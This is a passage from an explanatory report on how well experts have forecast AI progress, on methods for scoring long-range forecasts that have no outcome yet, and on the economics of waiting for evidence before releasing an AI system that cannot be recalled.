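| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

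On average, scores rose about 15% more than expected. The largest miss was on Cybench, partly because some respondents didn't extend the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

Their record on AI's effects was mixed. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total reached $30.4 billion. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a better one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

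Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the resolved questions as those who expected them later. One reason is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, differ in this way. Erdil expects advanced AI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is.

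Forecasts made in 2025 for the end of 2026 have mostly turned out too low. In October 2026, Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, graded his own forecasts and other people's. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most other panel members had expected even less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

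Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also treated benchmark scores as rising in a straight line. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, a straight line gives 8% a year later, while steady doubling gives 16%. By his account, the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and their predictions for the next six months usually came true within six to 18 months. That range is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as predicted.

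METR's time horizon approached LEAP's forecasts even faster. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implied a doubling about every seven months, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a new Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, as Forecasting Research Institute researchers noted when they published the results. Most of the growth that the experts expected by the end of the year had happened within 18 days of the survey opening.

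*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) revised this to between 70% and 90%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of 85%, and AI was speeding up research less than predicted. The largest error was about public attention, which also grew more slowly than expected. In the scenario, China merges its leading AI projects, which apparently had not happened.

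These grades depend on which predictions are included and what the results are compared with. The August assessment left out some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise from 65% does not necessarily mean that progress had sped up. METR's time horizon was growing at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the original model, but at 66% when compared with the published curve, which contained an error. Still, the outcomes fell between the forecasts in *AI 2027* and those in most surveys. A forecaster who had averaged the two in 2025 would have done better than one who relied on either alone.

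### The Millennium Prize problems

The biggest misses were in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind, and Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. Todd himself gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts were more optimistic in 2025, but still gave only a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040.

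On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem which concerns whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. The work took 88 hours, according to *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026). In October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics and is the subject of another Millennium problem. *AI штурмует теорію Янга — Миллса* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) describes the panel of five specialists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, that OpenAI asked to check the proof.

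On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified it the next day.

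The first of these results came 28 years before the survey's median. A forecaster who gave a median of 2054 and assumed a constant hazard rate would have put the chance of a solution by September 2026 at about 4%. Professional mathematicians also expected a longer wait. In 2025, Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* described AI as some distance from solving the Navier–Stokes problem. But the mathematician Terence Tao told the magazine that AI would solve thousands of open conjectures within a few years, including a few high-profile ones, and his prediction was much closer to what happened.

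Questions about even these successes would resolve differently under different rules. If a question requires only that AI substantially helped, the answer is yes. If it requires AI to have worked alone, the answer is open to argument, because OpenAI's researchers passed ideas between teams of AI agents and Alpöge chose the initial approach to the Riemann hypothesis. If it depends on the prize, it will stay open for at least two years, because a solution must appear in a journal and then stand for that long, according to ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. The Clay institute has not decided whether to reward Alpöge's proof, and its president notes that the rules date from before AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

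### Accuracy over decades

None of these records covers more than three years, and very few longer ones exist. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to grade, or depend on data that nobody kept collecting. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes an exception. In 1988, 13 professionals forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 professionals did the same and also forecast which national borders would change. The last answers came in 2022.

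The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The "base rate" columns show the score for forecasting the average frequency of change for every country. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

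| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Everyone's accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Expertise improved accuracy on nuclear weapons but made no difference on borders. In 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country did acquire them and 9% to the others, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%.

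A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well people could tell which countries would change and which wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As the forecast horizon grew from 5 to 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the non-specialists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The researchers favour political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps when events have regular causes that outsiders don't fully know. A country needs certain technology and strong motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

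This is encouraging but limited evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead. Only four people in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group counted as nuclear specialists, and just three countries went nuclear. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI moves faster. If Treisman is right, benchmark scores may be more like nuclear programmes, since they depend heavily on computing power and training methods, while the risk of catastrophe is more like the border questions because it also depends on how people respond to AI.

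Participants in 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave 5% for the first ten years and 11% for the first 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups nearly agreed about longer periods, giving 29% and 30% for 50 years and 40% and 42% for 100, so knowing which group had been more accurate would hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk through 2097. The specialists' better score may also reflect luck, because nobody can tell whether the risk in those years was actually low. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their lower forecasts would have scored worse than the others'.

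### How much to correct a new forecast

A forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated AI benchmark scores should raise her next forecast, but her record is a better reason to widen her range than to move its middle. Suppose she belongs to the group that Epoch AI studied and expects a score to rise by 30 points next year. In 2025, scores rose 15% more than that group expected, so she might change 30 to about 35. But the actual rises ranged from 0.6 to 1.7 times the expected ones, which would mean a rise of 18 to 51 points for her forecast.

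She also has less evidence than she would if each miss were independent. Todd's errors on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro and the panel's errors on time horizons have much the same cause, which is that AI kept improving at the faster rate that began in 2024. The tournament's forecasts from 2022 are partly separate evidence, since they missed progress that came earlier. Altogether she has perhaps two or three independent surprises.

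The questions that resolve early are also a biased sample. If a milestone forecast for 2054 happens in 2026, that shows the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2054 was too early until after 2054. Suppose forecasters gave each of 100 AI milestones a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Even if those probabilities were perfect, about five of the milestones would happen. A list of only those five would make the forecasters seem to have badly underestimated progress, so a fair count has to include the other 95. Benchmarks with published forecasts for fixed dates, like those in the 2025 survey, avoid this problem, and forecasters underestimated progress on them by less.

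Forecasters can also overcorrect after one period of fast progress. The time horizon doubled in 18 days during LEAP's survey because METR tested a new model, and anyone who extrapolated from that would expect it to grow more than a millionfold within a year. The forecasters who overestimated SWE-bench Verified in 2025 made a milder version of this mistake. Some of them had seen scores on other benchmarks climb quickly towards the maximum once they started to rise, and expected the same here.

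Forecasters should apply a correction only to the kind of question that produced it. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Raising those forecasts to make up for their errors on mathematics would have made the forecasts less accurate. People who expected the public to become much more worried about AI have so far needed to lower their forecasts.

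Whether faster AI progress should change someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on how she arrived at it. Suppose two people both put the risk this century at 1%. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will build AI powerful enough to cause extinction, and a 10% chance that such AI would cause it. If recent progress persuades her to raise the chance that it will be built to 30%, her estimate of the risk triples to 3%. The second is already 90% sure that such AI will be built, but sees only a 1.1% chance that it would cause extinction. Even if faster progress made her certain that it will be built, her estimate would rise only to 1.1%. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 study were closer to the second person. They already expected very capable AI by 2100, so AI's recent successes give them little reason to change their estimates of the risk.

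## Scoring forecasts that have no outcome yet

A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 can't be graded for decades, so a forecaster who spends 80 hours on one earns no more than someone who makes up a number. Several methods therefore compare a forecast with other people's forecasts, which are available immediately. These methods can encourage people to work harder, but they also give forecasters a reason to report what they expect others to say.

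### Why the Brier score needs an outcome

The Brier score, or squared error, is useful because nobody can improve her expected score by misreporting what she believes. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance and reports a probability r. Her expected score, which she wants to keep low, is:

0.2 × (1 − r)² + 0.8 × r²

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance of happening. Her score is the squared distance between her forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Her expected score is 0.16 if she reports 20%, 0.17 if she reports 10% or 30%, and 0.25 if she reports 50%. A rule under which the honest forecast has the best expected score is called a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between forecast and result is not proper, because her expected score for reporting a probability r would be 0.2 + 0.6r,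 and she would do best to report 0%.

A proper score also rewards research. Suppose a week of study has a one in three chance of moving a forecaster from 20% to 50%, and otherwise would move her to 5%. Her expected Brier score would improve from 0.16 to about 0.115.

Scoring a forecast usually depends on somebody eventually checking the answer. But some questions resolve too late for the forecasters to collect a reward, and a question about a policy that no government adopted has no observable answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding forecasts that nobody can check.

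Brier scoring also gives forecasters a reason to understate the risk of human extinction. Someone who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can be scored only if people survive, and in that case a forecast of 0% scores best. Lehmann compares this to asking an adviser how likely the firm that pays her is to go bankrupt.

Scoring can reward honest forecasts even if each forecast has only a small chance of being checked, as long as that chance doesn't depend on the outcome. Researchers could ask for forecasts about ten scientific studies and repeat only one, chosen at random, and honest forecasts would still have the best expected score. Forecasts of human extinction don't meet this condition, because forecasters can be paid only if extinction doesn't happen.

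### Two teams that predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose recruiting forecasters with good records and splitting them into two teams that have no contact. Each member predicts the median of the other team's forecasts. A member's prize falls as the squared distance between their prediction and that median grows.

For example, the prize might be $100 minus $1 times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between a forecaster's answer and the other team's median. If that median for a catastrophe by 2100 is 6%, someone who answered 4% receives $96 and someone who answered 15% receives $19. The organiser can pay them within days. If a forecaster believes that the other team is competent and trying hard, her best guess about its median should be close to her best guess about the truth.

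A forecaster who is rewarded for matching another team's answer might expect that team to be lazy. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If they all give the same answer, none of them gains by changing it, so each of the three answers is an equilibrium. The organiser can't tell whether the answer they agree on came from careful work.

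The two lazy equilibria disappear if Anna always works hard and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, because they can then win only by working hard too. The argument also assumes that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. This is reasonable for some questions, but the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study still disagreed widely after eight weeks of work.

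Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online each made ten forecasts for 30 June, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to three groups with different rules for winning $100 prizes. A separate group of 17 superforecasters competed for prizes based on their Brier scores.

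The table shows each group's median error on a scale where the control group's average is zero and lower numbers are better. "Whole range" also counts the low and high estimates that people gave for each quantity.

| Group | How people won a prize | Error of best guess | Error over whole range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier | Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
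| Reciprocal | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | Closeness to the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring improved accuracy over the control group. It did about as well as the Brier score for best guesses and slightly worse over the whole range. However, as Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of experts, who were rewarded for matching the outcome. Participants could reasonably treat that panel as a stand-in for the truth. The experiment doesn't show what happens when two equally skilled teams predict each other and neither is graded on the outcome.

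The second study did use two such teams, each with about a dozen experienced forecasters. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they forecast US deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change them. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They thought a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save more than 40,000 lives that year.

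Nobody can check that figure, but Karger and colleagues could compare the rankings with later studies. Those studies also found that bans on large gatherings had little effect, but they found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than many of the measures US authorities introduced.

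The forecasts of deaths without new policies are easier to grade. For 2020, the median forecast was 280,000 and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and the actual figure was about 317,000 in the first nine months alone. A forecaster who had correctly expected 317,000 would have lost prize money for forecasting that number.

### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

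Drazen Prelec proposed a different approach, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel says that AI will cause a catastrophe, but the typical panelist predicted that 20% would. Everyone who said yes receives ln(30 ÷ 20), or 0.41, and everyone who said no receives ln(70 ÷ 80), or −0.13. People also score higher for predicting the split accurately.

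The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who has seen alarming results thinks it more likely that others have seen them too. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts, so answering honestly should earn her the best score.

This method requires a large panel whose members began with the same probabilities, and it works for a choice between fixed answers but not for a probability on a continuous scale. In one application to long-term energy prices, experts who expected oil prices in Australia to rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 51%, would have scored well, but those who expected a rise between those ranges would have scored below zero. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the experts did not meet the method's assumptions.

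Most experiments on the truth serum have not really tested it, because researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most without explaining why. That statement alone can have a large effect. In one experiment, people who didn't actually have to donate said they would give 77% of their earnings, or 47% if they were told that honest answers would earn more. People who really had to donate gave 44%.

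### Markets that settle themselves

In a third approach, forecasters take turns and can learn from one another. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let each person see all the earlier forecasts before giving her own. After every forecast, a random draw decides whether the market closes. With a 1% chance each time, it would close after 100 forecasts on average. The last forecast then replaces the missing outcome. If it is r, someone who moved the market from p to q receives:

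r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The formula rewards a forecaster for bringing the market closer to the final forecast, using cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one probability distribution matches another. A forecaster who moves the market from 10% to 20% gains 0.085 if the final forecast is 25% and loses 0.037 if it is 10%. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything, so lazy agreement is less attractive than under reciprocal scoring.

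The final forecaster is a reasonable judge because she has seen the most evidence. If an earlier forecaster reports honestly and the others believe him, he should expect the final forecast to equal his own on average, for the same reason that he can't coherently expect his own future forecasts to move in one direction.

A forecaster could still try to influence the final forecast. Two forecasts that agree earn more when both are confident, so she may want to exaggerate to make later forecasters more confident. The market therefore pays the last few people a flat fee and rewards the others only if the new evidence that arrives after their turn is enough to outweigh an exaggeration.

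Suppose each later forecaster has a separate clue that is right 70% of the time. By the paper's formula, the final forecaster must have seen 45 such clues to guarantee that an earlier forecaster expects the final forecast to be within one percentage point of her true belief, whatever she reported.

The clues must also be independent of one another once the truth is known, and everyone must have started from the same probabilities. Forecasters must be rational, care only about their expected payment, and know that the same is true of the others. Even then, Srinivasan and colleagues prove only that honesty is a forecaster's best strategy if the others are honest. AI experts read many of the same papers and start from very different probabilities, so they would break at least two of these conditions. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also warns that traders must not care which outcome occurs, which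 would rule out many people who work in AI or own shares in AI companies.

Researchers have tested simpler versions, in which the market closes at a random time and the closing price determines the payments. In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) recruited six people to bet on the share of black balls in an urn. In each of ten rounds, three people traded in an ordinary market, which paid according to the true share, and the other three in a self-resolving one. Every minute, participants saw different balls drawn at random from the urn, and the two markets received the same set of draws.

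The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Nearly all of that difference came from one round in which the ordinary market closed at 72% although only 28% of the balls were black. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 for the self-resolving markets and 0.014 for the ordinary ones. In another round, both markets closed above 20% when only 1% of the balls were black, so agreement between the two markets did not show that they were right.

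The economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a beauty contest in which people try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams think self-resolving markets can avoid this problem, because the question is the only thing that everyone can see and coordinate on. One participant gave much the same explanation for betting the same way in both kinds of market. But the instructions had told participants that the closing price would represent the market's judgement in light of the draws, which may have encouraged them to take the question at face value.

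*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), a larger randomised comparison, again found self-resolving and ordinary markets about equally accurate. But participants used play money, and many failed a check of whether they understood the rules. Lehmann suggests that they may have treated both markets as ordinary ones. In an earlier experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

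Lehmann's review includes no proper field test. The nearest case is a market on whether psychology experiments would replicate. The experiments took too long, so researchers settled the market at its final prices. It correctly predicted 75% of the results, but the traders had bet expecting to be paid according to those results.

### Rewards for agreement

The best evidence for these methods is that they make people work harder. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people guessed which of two boxes was the right one and could do an extra unpaid task to see another marble drawn from it. People paid for guessing correctly did the most extra work. Those whose pay depended on other participants' answers did less, but more than those paid a flat fee, and the additional evidence improved their guesses.

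The main objection to rewarding agreement is that it can also reward a shared mistake or encourage people to ignore what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of a game that pays two people for labelling a picture the same way. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

The same happens with probabilities. In the model behind reciprocal scoring, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and her best answer is a weighted average of her own estimate and the one she expects from others. If she believes 10%, expects the other team to say 4%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, she should answer 5.5%. After the COVID-19 tournament, seven of the 19 people who completed a survey admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They estimated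 the average difference at 15%.

Karger and colleagues argue that a forecaster has little reason to expect bias from a team with an excellent record. AI is a hard case for this argument because the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated its progress. A forecaster who expected them to do so would have earned more by repeating their underestimate than by reporting their own view.

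Their answer to private knowledge is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But whoever finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median. The argument also fails for confidential evidence, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's report, because outsiders can't find it however many look.

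To discourage laziness and cheating, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, requiring visible contributions to discussions and using more than two teams. These precautions matter because people learn to exploit such payments. When online workers repeatedly played a simple game that paid them for matching reports, they soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, while a control group paid a flat fee was more honest.

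Because people are deeply split over AI risk, the draw for teams could decide who wins the prize if members simply give their own views. In a team of 11, the median would come from whichever camp, sceptical or concerned, had at least six members. An organiser could instead ask everyone to predict each camp's median separately, as another group of researchers proposed for four schools of thought about China. This would reward people for understanding both sides, though it wouldn't show which side was right.

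Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call scores based on other people's judgements a "silver standard" and advise treating them warily. They propose that forecasters answer each long-range question and also predict the other team's answer, so that they get some feedback within days and an outcome-based score later. Researchers could also use short-range questions to check whether the same people do well on both kinds of score.

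There is some evidence that comparing unresolved forecasts with the crowd's combined forecast helps identify skilled forecasters. Using data from two past tournaments, researchers scored resolved forecasts against outcomes and unresolved ones against the crowd's forecast. These scores identified skilled forecasters better than past accuracy alone, mainly while few questions had resolved, though the advantage was much clearer in one tournament than in the other. An employer with only a short record to judge from could use such scores to decide whom to hire, but a forecaster who correctly disagreed with the crowd would score poorly until the question resolved.

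Some newer designs are meant to bring out the evidence behind a forecast. *Evidence Markets* (2026) bases the final settlement on evidence that outsiders can inspect, rather than on traders' beliefs. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market in which participants share what they know in a chat. A random draw then picks the winning side, and a final price of 30% gives "yes" a 30% chance of winning. Sharing evidence helps with knowledge that only one person holds, but participants who share a misreading of that evidence could still win the prize.

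### The disputed LEAP question

Scoring forecasts against other people's opinions can also mislead readers, as happened with the first LEAP report. The survey asked experts to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid AI progress as the best description at the end of 2030, as quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The report originally presented the average prediction for rapid progress, 23% of panelists, as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

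The predicted share of the panel that will call progress rapid can't be read as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be moderate and that 30% of the panel will wrongly call it rapid. Another sees a 30% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will call it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody will. Under the squared-error scoring that LEAP used, both should answer 30%, although the first expert gives rapid progress no chance. If LEAP had scored answers by their absolute distance from the result, the second expert's best answer would have been 0%.

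Respondents had to read three and a half pages describing the scenarios, and titotal reports that at least one superforecaster later admitted answering the wrong question. Others may have done the same, so even the corrected wording, that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", may not describe what every respondent meant.

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute defends asking panel members to predict how their colleagues will vote. He argues that if one member, Bob, will call progress rapid whatever happens, Bob's prediction of the other votes may be more useful than his own opinion. titotal replies that a single question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. An expert who expects rapid progress and trusts her colleagues' judgment could give the same answer as one who thinks they vote at random.

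titotal suggests asking experts directly how likely rapid progress is, and then asking how the panel would vote in each case. The extra answers would also provide a check. If someone expects 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" overall, 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, her implied chance of rapid progress is (36 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 23%. If she gave a very different figure when asked directly, she probably misunderstood one of the questions.

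### Tied-up money in long-dated markets

Ordinary prediction markets avoid these problems by paying according to the event itself, but traders may have to wait years for their money. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects to gain 10 cents, which is attractive if the market resolves tomorrow. But if it resolves in five years, she could earn about 11 cents with much less risk by putting the 50 cents in a bond paying 4% a year.

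The delay also pulls prices towards 50%. Suppose a contract is worth 20 cents. If the price drops to 18 cents, a buyer expects a return of 2 ÷ 18, or 11%. If it rises to 22 cents, someone betting against the event pays 78 cents for a contract worth 80 and expects a return of 2.6%. Traders therefore have more reason to correct a price that is too low than one that is too high, so unlikely events stay overpriced.

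A study of 1,787 markets on the platform Intrade found that prices matched outcomes fairly well shortly before a market closed but were biased by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points for distant events. For a danger with a true probability of 2%, an error that large would matter more than most disagreements between traders.

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction market platforms, now pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, too recently for researchers to measure the effect on prices in long-dated markets. Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders, comparing events four days away with events two years away. Without interest, the traders put 75% of their wealth into the four-day market but only 17% into the two-year market. Paying interest raised the two-year share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy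 caused by the longer wait.

The simulation probably understates the problem. Its two-year wait shifted prices by only 0.7 percentage points, far less than the study of Intrade found, and language models may trade more rationally than people do. Questions about AI can also stay open for decades. The platforms pay about as much interest as a savings account, so people who could invest in shares may still prefer to. And if traders think the market price of human extinction is too low, interest gives them no reason to buy and hold, because they could never collect their winnings. They could profit only by selling to someone else first, which again means betting on other traders' opinions.

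## Deciding whether to act now or wait for evidence

Even with a forecast that has scored well, a government still has to decide when to act. A ministry that sees a 10% chance of some danger from AI can pay for a precaution today or wait a year in the hope of learning whether the danger is real. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Economists worked out much of the math for it in the 1970s while debating what to do with forests and wild land.

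### What waiting is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied when to develop land that nobody can restore afterwards, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) gives the simplest version of the problem. A planner can build now or later, and once she builds, she can't undo it. By the later date, she will know whether the land is worth more built on or left wild.

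Suppose building is equally likely to turn out 30 better than preservation or 20 worse. The average gain is 5, so a planner who works only with averages builds at once. If she waits, she will build only in the good case, and her average gain from the later period is 0.5 × 30, or 15. The extra 10 is the quasi-option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open because information may arrive before she has to make it:

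quasi-option value = average of the better choice in each case − the better of the two averages

The value of extra information can't be negative, because someone who has it can always make the choice she would have made without it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) applied the same idea to a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make too many irreversible decisions, even if they aren't averse to risk.

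The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting has this value only if information might arrive during the wait, the choice would be hard to reverse, and the option will still be available afterwards. For example, a planner deciding whether to construct a building gains nothing by waiting for evidence if they will know no more next year, and has little reason to wait if the building could be demolished cheaply.

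Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. In their standard example, which Fisher summarises, a firm can build a factory that it could never resell. Say the factory costs $900,000 and earns $100,000 a year at the current price of its product, starting immediately. Next year that price will rise or fall by half, with equal probability, and then stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1.1 million on average, so building today yields an average gain of $200,000. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields an average gain of about $341,000 in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, even though building today would be profitable on average.

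Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the general rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Some firms seem to follow this rule. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* finds that the theory explains both the size and timing of investments by Canadian copper mines fairly well.

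### Releasing a system that nobody can recall

Suppose a company can release an AI system that it could never withdraw. There is a 70% chance that the release will do good worth 100 and a 30% chance that it will do net harm of 200. Releasing it today is worth:

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10

A year's delay multiplies any later value by 0.9. Let q be the chance that the company learns the truth during that year. If it learns the truth, it will release the system only if it is good, and this option is worth 0.7 × 100, or 70, on average. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble as before, worth 10.

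value of waiting = 0.9 × [70q + 10(1 − q)] = 9 + 54q

This is more than 10 if q is above 1/54, or about 0.02. A 2% chance of learning the truth is enough to justify a year's delay, because the delay loses only 1 and the information could prevent a loss of 200.

The company may also lose the opportunity to release at all, for example because a competitor takes its market. If there is a 20% chance of that during the year, the value of waiting falls to 0.8 × (9 + 54q), or 7.2 + 43.2q. Waiting is then better only if q is above about 0.065.

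Quasi-option value is easy to misuse in a decision like this. With q at 0.1, the quasi-option value is 5.4, which is less than the 10 from releasing today. Someone who compared those two figures would release the system, although waiting is worth 14.4. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that quasi-option value covers only what the company gains by learning. The full value of waiting also includes the 9 the company would get by releasing a year later without learning anything. Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures how much better off the company is for being able to wait, which here is 14.4 − 10, or 4.4. The two concepts give the same number only in special cases, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent.

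For a single decision-maker, evidence can be worth waiting for even if it is too weak to settle the public argument. Suppose a company's system has a 70% chance of being good, in which case releasing it is worth 100, and a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case releasing it loses 200. Releasing it today has an expected value of 10. Now suppose a year of testing is certain to produce a result, and the test passes 90% of good systems and half of harmful ones. If the company releases the system only if it passes, the expected value is 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 200, or 33. A 10% reduction for the year's delay leaves 29.7, about three times the value of releasing today. Yet a good system is only 1.8 times as likely to pass as a harmful one, and a likelihood ratio that low is far too little to bring sceptics and pessimists together.

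### Paying for a precaution

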